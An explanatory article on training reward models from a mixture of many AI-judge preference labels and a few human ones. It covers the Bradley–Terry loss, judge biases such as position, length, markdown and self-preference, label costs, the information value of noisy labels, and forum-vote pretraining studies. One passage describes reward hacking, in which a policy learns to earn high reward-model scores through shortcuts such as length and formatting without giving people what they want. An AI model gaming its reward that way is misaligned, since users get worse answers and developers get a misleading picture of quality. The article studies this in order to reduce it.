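# Reward models trained on many AI preference labels and a few human ones

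## What is a mixed-label reward model, and why build one?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that estimates how much people will like the answer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models in place of human judges because training produces far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model, to give answers its users would like, each training step produced 2,048 new answers to score.

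Reward models learn from preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt the labeler preferred. At first the labeler was always a person. Since late 2022 it has often been a language model, at a small fraction of the price. A mixed-label reward model learns from both kinds of label. Typically the developer has many AI labels and few human ones, and hopes the human labels will correct the errors in the AI labels.

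### What people label, and how a reward model learns from it

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 human-labeled comparisons. An annotator saw a conversation and two possible next replies from different language models, then picked a nonzero number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The annotator had to justify the choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five people labeled each pair independently. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed best, discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart, and averaged the rest. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

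A label of this kind is relative. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even when both answers are wrong, the label carries information as long as one is less wrong than the other. Developers also commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as follows. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

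$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the labeler actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.69. If the label favors A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label favors B, which had a predicted probability of about 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the gap when the label agrees with the scores and narrows or reverses it when the label disagrees. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores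 of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss.

Each label pushes on the gap with a strength of one minus the probability of the chosen answer, so in this example a label for A pushes with a strength of 0.31 and a label for B with a strength of 0.69. This matters for mixed labels because the loss treats correct and mistaken labels the same way. Here, a mistaken label that contradicts the current scores pushes more than twice as hard as a correct label that confirms them.

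Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before stating their scores in text. NVIDIA trained the one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every point by which its scores and ranking differed from the labeled ones. This kind of model still learns from preference labels, but with a different loss.

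Three more terms come up often. The policy is the language model that developers train to earn high scores from the reward model. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. Best-of-N samples N answers to a prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists ranking outputs among the uses of reward models, and best-of-N is a simple case of this. Direct preference optimization (DPO), invented by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, scoring each answer by how much likelier the policy makes it than a frozen reference model does.

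### How a language model makes a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, gives a simple recipe for prompting a judge model. The prompt opens with instructions. For judging summaries, the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a handbook for human annotators would. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text and the two candidate summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=".

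The natural continuation is a "1" or a "2". The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to these two digits instead of a generated answer, and rescaled them to sum to 1. The result is a soft label, such as 0.7 for the first summary and 0.3 for the second.

They then ran the whole process again with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results. If a judge model gives a summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.7. This step matters because the models sometimes favored a position regardless of which summary was in it. The largest model they tested, PaLM 2 L, picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second.

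With an ordinary yes-or-no label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85 and rises beyond it, so the reward model learns a smaller gap when the judge model is less certain. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. However, having the judge model reason aloud before choosing pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and they got the best results by restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

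The wording of the prompt makes some difference, but the size of the judge model matters more. Lee and colleagues measured the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which the AI label and the human label choose the same answer. On summaries, a bare instruction gave 76.1% agreement, and detailed instructions plus a request for reasoning gave 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered the rate to 69.8%. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, the rate was 62.7%. Human annotators of the same dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time.

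Reading off token probabilities has since become less common. According to Lambert, developers now more often let the judge model explain its reasoning before stating its choice. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related procedure for its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge every comparison four times, randomly shuffling the order of the answers.

### Labels from votes and rules

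Heuristic labels don't require a person or a judge model to evaluate each comparison. They come from a simple rule or from actions people took for other reasons.

*WorldPM* (2025) was trained on preferences derived from votes on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The researchers drew two answers to the same question at random and marked the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. People cast those votes, but nobody asked them to compare the two answers, so the labels are not human labels in the sense of HelpSteer3.

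*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests a much cruder rule, in which a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt and the larger one's answer is marked as better. With two small Qwen models, of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the rule matched the labels of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Training on either set of labels gave comparable results on all but one benchmark. This is striking because the rule does not depend on what the answers say, although agreement with GPT-4o is not the same as agreement with people. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. For instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g", Lambert describes a trick that needs no checking, which is to generate one answer with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, and prefer the first.

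### What the labels cost

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label from a strong model costs less than one cent. These are a practitioner's estimates without an itemized calculation, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $100,000 or more with human annotators and under $1,000 with a judge model.

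Lee and colleagues made an older estimate using list prices from September 2023. An AI label took two passes through GPT-4, each with 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning, and cost $0.06 per comparison. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post and two summaries. Human labels therefore cost about 11 times as much as AI labels then, and cost at least 100 times as much on Lambert's numbers. The two estimates assume different kinds of human work, so they don't establish a precise trend, but AI labels have not become more expensive relative to human ones.

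Buying human labels is also harder than the price per label suggests. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a team cannot easily postpone if it turns out to need the data later than planned. With a judge model, a team can change its definition of a good answer by editing the prompt and relabeling everything.

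Human labels are still useful because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, they have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human annotators disagree and make mistakes, but many of those mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. A judge model makes the same mistake every time, and the reward model learns it.

### From human labels to mixtures

The first reward models for language models relied on human labels alone, typically tens of thousands of them. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the human labels with AI labels in *Constitutional AI*. People judged which answers were more helpful, and a language model judged which were more harmless.

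For the harmlessness labels, the researchers wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each comparison, they gave the judge model the two answers and one principle drawn at random. This produced 182,831 AI labels, which they pooled with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness to train a single reward model. Humans therefore supplied about 43% of all labels but none of those on harmlessness. The researchers noted that they could have mixed human and AI labels on both topics, but they wanted to show that AI labels could work for harmlessness without human ones.

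Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one whose reward model was trained on human labels for both topics. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the AI labels, because the human harmlessness labels were collected under different instructions from those used in the evaluation. Annotators had originally just picked the more harmless answer, which was often the one that dodged the question. By the time of the evaluation, Anthropic was telling crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over a dodge if both were equally harmless.

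The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the labels, because the Constitutional AI assistant had gone through a separate stage of rewriting its own answers. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model that learned from human labels, while RLAIF uses AI labels instead. The team took existing human-labeled datasets for three tasks and had PaLM 2 L label the same comparisons. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then trained a policy against each reward model. Human evaluators judged the policies against a baseline, the model before reinforcement learning.

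| Task and measure | Human labels (RLHF) | AI labels (RLAIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

On the first two tasks the differences were not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two policies head to head split about evenly. On harmlessness, the policy trained with AI labels was clearly better. The reward models trained on AI labels produced these similar or better policies even though, on human labels they had not seen, they picked the human choice less often on all three tasks, for example 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue. These were 2023 models on short and fairly easy tasks, so the result may not hold for newer models or harder tasks.

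The same study included an early test of mixing and found no gain from it. The team trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, a difference small enough to be noise. But human labels were plentiful in this test, so it could not show what AI labels add when human ones are scarce. The researchers suggested, but had not tried, training with AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards, and using far more AI labels than human ones.

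Since then researchers have developed five ways of combining the sources:

- Sequential training starts with the cheap labels and finishes with the human ones, an order that goes back to what Anthropic researchers called preference model pretraining.
- Pooled training puts all the labels into one set, where a human label can count for more than an AI label.
- Statistical correction uses comparisons that have both a human and an AI label to measure how the AI labels err, and then removes that error from the estimate based on the large AI-labeled set.
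- Routing sends people only the comparisons where a human label should help most and leaves the rest to the judge model.
- Guided annotation spends the human labels on improving the judge model, which then labels the large set, as in the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

### What published reward models use

Recent technical reports show every arrangement, from purely human labels to none at all.

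NVIDIA has stayed closest to human labels. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference use only human labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, in December 2025, the company combined HelpSteer3 with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and added a synthetic set of safety examples. As in Constitutional AI, the split between human and synthetic labels follows topic. Here the reason was practical, because unsafe prompts had been filtered out of HelpSteer3 and the human labels did not cover them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA listed HelpSteer3, the Arena votes and some newly collected human labels, with no synthetic safety set, and used written principles to guide the reward model on safety.

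DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3. *ConsistRM* (2026) goes further and uses no human-annotated training data. It trains a generative reward model on the model's own judgments and rewards it for being consistent.

Other projects mix the sources in ways that make the human fraction hard to state. The training set for *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) holds about 420,000 pairs: 80,000 each from the public collections Skywork-Reward and Tülu 3, 80,000 labeled by GPT-4o, and 180,000 built mostly by checking answers with a program. The researchers trained their largest model on these four groups in the ratio 5:1:1:1, so Skywork-Reward supplied 19% of the available pairs but more than 60% of the training examples. Skywork-Reward itself blends human and AI labels, which obscures the human share of the whole. *Rewarding Creativity*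 (2026) trains a reward model for storytelling on human judgments first and then refines it on pairs where several AI judges agreed, reversing the usual order of sequential training. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, tuned *Olmo 3* (2025) on a combination of heuristic labels from the larger-model rule and labels from a GPT judge, and found that the two improved different skills.

Few of these mixtures have human and AI labels that cover the same material. In the others, either each source has its own topic, or the blend came ready-made with a public dataset. The largest companies' practices are less clear. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that people across the industry regard human data as a major competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues observed that, as of May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists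 to annotate data, although they had the strongest judge models in the world.

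## What is wrong with AI labels, and does having more of them help?

AI labels are cheap enough that a developer can always buy more, but more labels only help with random errors. If a judge model sometimes picks the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the answers, its mistakes favor every kind of answer about equally, so they cancel out over many labels and the reward model still learns which kind people like. Systematic errors follow something in the answers, such as bullet points or length. They push the scores in the same direction every time, so extra labels only teach the reward model the mistake more precisely.

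Suppose people prefer the formatted version of an answer to the plain one 57% of the time, and a judge model prefers it 90% of the time. An estimate from 100 AI labels will be near 90%, give or take 3 points. With 10,000 labels the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 33 points too high. In Bradley–Terry terms, the human preferences imply a score bonus of about 0.28 for formatting, but the reward model learns a bonus of about 2.2.

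Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy drifts toward whatever earns a high score. In reward hacking, a policy scores well without giving people what they want. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to noisy labels and partly to shortcuts such as length and style (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*).

### What a noisy label is worth

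Random errors have a price that one can calculate. Take a nearly tied pair, where the true gap in scores, Δ, is close to zero. A person picks answer A with probability p = σ(Δ), which is about 1/2 + Δ/4. Now suppose that an AI label is a human label reversed at random with probability e. It favors A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

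The errors multiply the signal, which is how far the labels lean from 50–50 on average, by 1 − 2e. They barely change the scatter, because each label was already close to a coin flip. Scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. Each AI label therefore carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a human label. Fisher information, the formal measure, gives the same ratio. It is 1/4 for a human label on a tied pair and (1 − 2e)²/4 for an AI label.

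| Agreement with human labels | Value of one AI label, in human labels | AI labels needed to replace one human label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 68% | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

The 68% row is based on a real case. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge model, matched 68.12% of individual Chatbot Arena votes, with ties removed. At that rate 1 − 2e is 0.3624 and its square is 0.131, so 110,000 AI labels carry about as much information as 14,400 human ones. They carry less on lopsided pairs. If nine in ten people would pick A, an AI label with the same error rate carries only about 5% of the information in a human label.

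AI labels would still be a cheap way to get 14,400 labels' worth of information. As long as e is below one half, q stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough labels the reward model scores the right answer higher but understates the gap. All of this depends on the errors being random.

### Errors that do not average out

AI labels are wrong more often on some pairs than on others. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, compared AI labels with the consensus of four human annotators on 100 pairs. When the three AI judges agreed, their label matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% when they split 2–1. This unevenness does little harm by itself, because a developer can discard the pairs with split votes. Errors do more harm when they correlate with a feature of the answers.

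AI judges and people prefer different things in data analysis reports. *DSArena* (2026) compared human choices with those of three judge models on 500 pairs of reports. People more often favored the visually richer report, while the judges rewarded heavier use of tools, formal validation and statistical support. A reward model trained on the judges' labels would learn the judges' preferences, and adding more of those labels would not correct this.

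Adding more AI judges doesn't reliably fix the errors either. If seven judges were each right 68% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, combined eight judge models by majority vote. The panel agreed with people less often than Qwen3-8B, a single small model trained on human preferences.

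The best-known mistake that AI judges share is letting the order of the answers affect their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared, and showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position exactly half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from half by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Asking a judge the same question again does not expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias but also the most repeatable verdicts, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992.

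Order bias is easy to neutralize. Shuffling the answers, as DeepSeek did, turns it into random error, which more labels can average out. An answer's length and formatting stay the same wherever it appears, so shuffling doesn't correct the biases they cause.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the difference in length and the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, a slight preference for the shorter answer. Norman and colleagues had tested the same models, so the results probably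 differ because the answer pairs did. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may be fuller or just wordier, but Soumik's pairs hold the content fixed, which makes them the more relevant test for a policy that might learn to pad its answers.

Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. When Soumik offered the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code for headings and bullet points, the score in favor of markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be 50% or 65%, but that uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the humans and most of the judges. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and results for newer ones may differ.

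A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure, because a strong model that picks its own answer may simply be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models score the answers of 20 language models to 100 questions. They kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale, counted how often each judge picked its own answer, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not involve its answers. Stronger models were not reliably fairer, and some that could easily tell good answers from bad ones still favored their own. Having the judge compare answers one quality at a time cut the bias by 31.5% on average. A weakness of the method is that language models decided which answers counted as equally good. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with those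 decisions 79.8% of the time.

Finally, a judge model may lack the knowledge needed to identify the right answer. Norman and colleagues tested judge models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled by objective correctness. Guessing would score about 50%. Qwen 3 8B scored 64.5%, GPT-4o 66.7%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may understate how accurate the newer models can be.

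A model's knowledge varies by topic, so one overall agreement rate can hide large differences in accuracy. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against arena votes. The better one predicted the response people preferred in 87.5% of mathematics comparisons and 73.9% of coding comparisons. If it were used as a labeler, each label would be worth 0.56 of a human vote in mathematics and 0.23 in coding, even if we generously assume that all its errors are random.

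### How good are the human labels?

People disagree with each other too. On MT-Bench, according to figures that Yang and colleagues cite, two people chose the same answer 81–82% of the time, compared with 73–77% for the summaries that Lee and colleagues used. Some of these disagreements are mistakes and others are real differences in taste, but a single label doesn't show which.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, blame human errors on fatigue, personal standards, inattention and lack of expertise, though they did not measure how much each contributes. They did estimate the total. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels contradicting a classifier's confident predictions, on five public datasets:

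| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last column shows how often a label went against the classifier's prediction, which is not an error rate, and Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged items. A classifier that cannot predict people's choices will flag many sound labels, and one that guessed would flag about half of all labels. SHP is also a special case because its labels come from Reddit votes, which makes them heuristic labels in the sense used here. HH-RLHF combines two sets of comparisons, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question should win in the first set and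 lose in the second, so a classifier given both may flag labels that are correct under the instructions for their own set.

Unflagged labels can also be wrong. A judge model that always rewards bullet points is easy to predict, so its labels will look clean. The 6.1% for UltraFeedback is therefore some evidence of GPT-4's consistency, but very little evidence of whether people would agree with it. The same limit applies to methods that filter out suspicious labels during training. When Pan and colleagues deliberately reversed 20% of the training labels, their filter reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, but they acknowledge that it may fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern.

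### Why a 68% agreement rate means little by itself

The estimate of 14,400 labels blamed the judge model for every disagreement. If people often disagree with each other, that is unfair. Suppose instead that an AI label behaves like the vote of one more person, reversed at random with probability e. If two people agree at rate h, the AI label agrees with a person at rate g, where

$$2g-1 = (1-2e)(2h-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-2e = \frac{2g-1}{2h-1}.$$

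With g fixed at 68%, the value of the same 110,000 AI labels changes enormously with h:

| Agreement between two people | Error rate of the AI labels | Worth of 110,000 AI labels, in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 14,000 |
| 90% | 28% | 22,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 40,000 |
| 75% | 14% | 57,000 |
| 68% | 0% | 110,000 |

So the same 68% could come from a mediocre judge or one as good as another voter. It is hard to know which for arena votes, because usually only the visitor who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, which leaves no second vote for comparison. The table also assumes that errors are random. If the 32% of disagreements come mostly from the judge favoring markdown, the last column is far too optimistic in every row. To find out, a developer has to read the disagreements and check whether the judge keeps choosing the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

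The two rates also have to cover the same comparisons. Lee and colleagues measured their judge's agreement on summaries using only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the judge's 78% agreement doesn't establish that it is at least as good as a person.

Ties cause a similar problem. Norman and colleagues left out comparisons that people had called a tie, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench 84.3% of the time. Soumik counted ties, and the same model agreed only 69.5% of the time on a sample from the same benchmark, even with the most effective prompt.

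Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With no ties and each position winning half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 1 − 2e, where e is the disagreement rate. This is the same factor that shrinks the signal of a noisy label. An agreement rate of 68% then gives a kappa of 0.36. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels at a rate of 84.9%, but the researchers report a kappa of only 0.51 and attribute the drop to chance. Chance cannot explain the whole drop, because the formula gives 0.70 with two equally likely verdicts and 0.77 with three. Their kappa probably includes the tied comparisons that the agreement rate leaves out.

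Human disagreement also limits how well a preference benchmark can distinguish between judges. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges agreed with the human labels between 78.8% and 85.1% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with each other. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, the same judges ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar scores on MT-Bench but are 32 points apart on JudgeBench.

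### When AI labels are better than crowd labels

Human preference is often the wrong standard for mathematics and code. A crowd worker who cannot follow a proof can judge it by little except how it looks. A program can run tests or compare the final result with the correct one, and a confident tone will rarely affect the outcome.

Strong judge models now do well on such questions even without running anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro is right 96.4% of the time on JudgeBench. If correctness is the standard, and again assuming random errors, a label from it carries 0.86 of the information in a perfect label, while a label from a person who is right 80% of the time carries 0.36. The 80% is only an illustration, because Norman and colleagues did not give the JudgeBench questions to a crowd. Trained specialists might do as well as the best judge models, but ordinary crowd workers seem very unlikely to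 be right 96% of the time on difficult mathematics and code. The case for AI labels would be much weaker with GPT-4o as the judge, since its accuracy is 66.7%.

Harmlessness may be another example, since Lee and colleagues got a more harmless policy from AI labels than from human labels. In that case, the instructions given to the crowd may have been as much at fault as the crowd's judgment.

Many tasks have a checkable part and a part that depends on taste. In data analysis, for example, a statistical test is either valid or not, but only readers can say whether the report was useful to them. *DSArena* suggests using human preferences to assess usefulness and presentation, and automated checks or judge models to assess statistical rigor.

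## Does it help to train on cheap labels first and human labels second?

The simplest way to combine cheap and human labels is to train on the cheap ones first and the human ones second. In most published tests, this works better than training on the human labels alone. The gain is largest when the second set has only a few thousand labels, and it nearly vanishes for a large model when the second set has 800,000. However, most of this evidence comes from training first on forum votes and other cheap signals, and only a little comes from training first on AI labels.

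### What happens in each stage

The developer starts from a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a scoring head. This head is a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. In the first stage, the developer trains the network on the cheap labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, often in a single pass over the data. In the second stage, the developer continues training from the resulting weights on the human labels, usually with the same loss.

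Normally all the weights carry over, including the head, but a developer can also keep the body of the network and start with a new head. The head determines which features of an answer raise the score, so replacing it discards what the model learned from the cheap labels about which features are good, but keeps the features themselves. This may be worthwhile if the cheap labels measure something very different from what people want, although the new head must then be trained from scratch on the human labels. A head has only a few thousand parameters, but they have a large effect on the reward. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains only a head, on top of a frozen model that handles text and images, and finds that the choice of comparisons determines which reward the head learns.

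The second stage is often gentler than the first. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to a tenth of its first-stage value and reduced the batch size from 512 pairs to 32. Many developers also use early stopping, which means they hold back some human labels, check the loss on them at intervals, and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss.

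Without such precautions, a network with billions of parameters can memorize a few thousand human labels, including the mistakes, and get worse on new comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, recommends a single pass over the labels for this reason, but that is too strict as a general rule. Askell and colleagues made one pass over a set of summary comparisons but four over some smaller sets, because the extra passes improved the results.

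The second stage can also erase too much or too little of the first. For example, the formatting bonus from the previous section should be 0.28 but was 2.2 after training on AI labels. The reward model therefore overestimates the formatted answer's chance of winning by 33 percentage points, so a training step on human-labeled pairs that differ only in formatting initially lowers the bonus by an average of 0.33 times the step size. After 250 steps with a step size of 0.04, the bonus falls to about 1.0 if half of the human comparisons differ in formatting, but only to about 2.0 if one in twenty does.

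With enough steps the bonus would reach 0.28 in both cases, but by then a large network might have memorized the human labels. Real networks adjust many features at once, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, a short second stage mainly corrects the mistakes that the human comparisons often expose, and a theorem shows that fine-tuning can leave false cues in place. For the same reason, useful knowledge that the human set doesn't cover tends to survive, which is why the method can work.

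### The first experiments

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, called the first stage, on cheap labels, preference model pretraining. They built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by scoring each answer on its upvotes, adding a point if the asker had accepted it, and pairing answers with different scores. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. For 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, they used edits that reverted suspected vandalism and counted the restored text as better than the text it replaced.

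They then fine-tuned the models on seven tasks: human comparisons of summaries, a test of common sense, and five sets of questions about ethics. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, training on cheap labels first clearly raised average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less. It is encouraging that votes on programming answers helped with summaries at all. However, only the summary task used people's preferences between answers, so the averages are weaker evidence about human labels than they seem.

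The form of the cheap labels also mattered. In ranked pretraining, the model learned to score the preferred answer, A, above the other answer, B. Binary pretraining put a tag in front of each text and split every comparison in two, so the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". Binary pretraining led to accuracy about 5 points higher than ranked pretraining after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and about 2 points higher after 5,000.

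Their explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches a detailed ordering, which the second stage must undo wherever people would order things differently. Binary pretraining only separates good from bad, so it leaves less to undo. To test this, they invented 676 symbols with an arbitrary ranking, pretrained models on scrambled versions of the ranking, and fine-tuned the models on the original. Models pretrained on more scrambled rankings needed more fine-tuning data, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Binary pretraining did about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking.

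So training on cheap labels first can hurt if they disagree enough with the human ones. In a less artificial example from the same study, pretraining with the preference loss alone usually transferred badly, and was often worse than no pretraining. Pretraining worked after the researchers added a second loss that trained the model to reproduce the better text in each pair. They suspect that a model trained with the preference loss alone can rely on trivial cues such as length, while learning to write the better text forces it to use the content.

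### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the idea at a much larger scale in May 2025. The researchers first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. Stack Exchange gave the best results on every benchmark, including 84.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from its mathematics board alone worked about as well as pairs from the whole network, even on general chat. The team then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass.

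The paper describes this as following the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, but the models learned directly to score one answer above another, which Askell's team called the ranked approach. Pairs without tags can evidently work well at this scale, although nobody has shown that tags would not work better.

For the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three public datasets, starting once from *WorldPM* and once from the ordinary Qwen model. They call all three human preference datasets, but only the smallest clearly is one:

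- HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained human annotators.
- UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000 comparisons, which GPT-4 labeled.
- The RLHFlow collection has about 800,000 and appears to pool human and AI labels from many public sources.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the forum stage added on average, calculated from the published scores. Those scores are corrected for answer length and markdown.

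| Tests | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B: tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code (8) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| 72B: polished answers with hidden flaws (3) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 72B: subjective preferences (3) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 72B: safety (4) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 72B: all 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 7B: all 18 tests | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

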